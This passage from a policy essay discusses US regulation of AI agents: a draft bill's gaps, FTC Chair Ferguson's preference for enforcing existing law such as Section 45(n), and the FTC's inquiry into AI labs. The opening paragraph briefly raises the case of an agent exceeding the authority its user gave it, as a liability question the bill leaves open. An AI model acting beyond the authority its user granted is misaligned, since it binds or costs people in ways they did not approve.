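Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft bill does not settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. The bill is written for agents that enter platforms through a separate interface and does not address those that control the user's own browser, as Operator did. It also counts a hobbyist who runs an agent for her own use as a provider, so she would have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a platform's interface.

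### Trying existing law first

Ferguson wants existing law tried first. He said in September that even if it proves inadequate, lawmakers should not listen only to the established companies about how to regulate them. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports that his predecessor, Lina Khan, has also called for enforcing existing laws against dangerous AI products. But Khan's FTC, which brought the Rytr case that Ferguson opposed, was willing to sue before anyone had shown harm, and he objected to that.

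Waiting before adding new rules is reasonable when an operator charges its own users. Section 45(n) already covers most of the pump case, and a court could write a precise order without a new statute. Existing law lacks a way to return the money in such cases, and Ferguson himself has been asking Congress for one since 2023. Waiting is harder to defend when the harm falls on outsiders, because the unfairness test protects them only if they count as consumers, and none of the loyalty or reliance proposals would change that.

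His approach also needs cases. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) describes the FTC's inquiry into AI labs as industry-wide. That inquiry would not change the law if it ended in private assurances or a settlement. Congress would learn more from a contested case against one operator, even if the FTC lost, because a judge would have to say which part of the test the FTC had not met.
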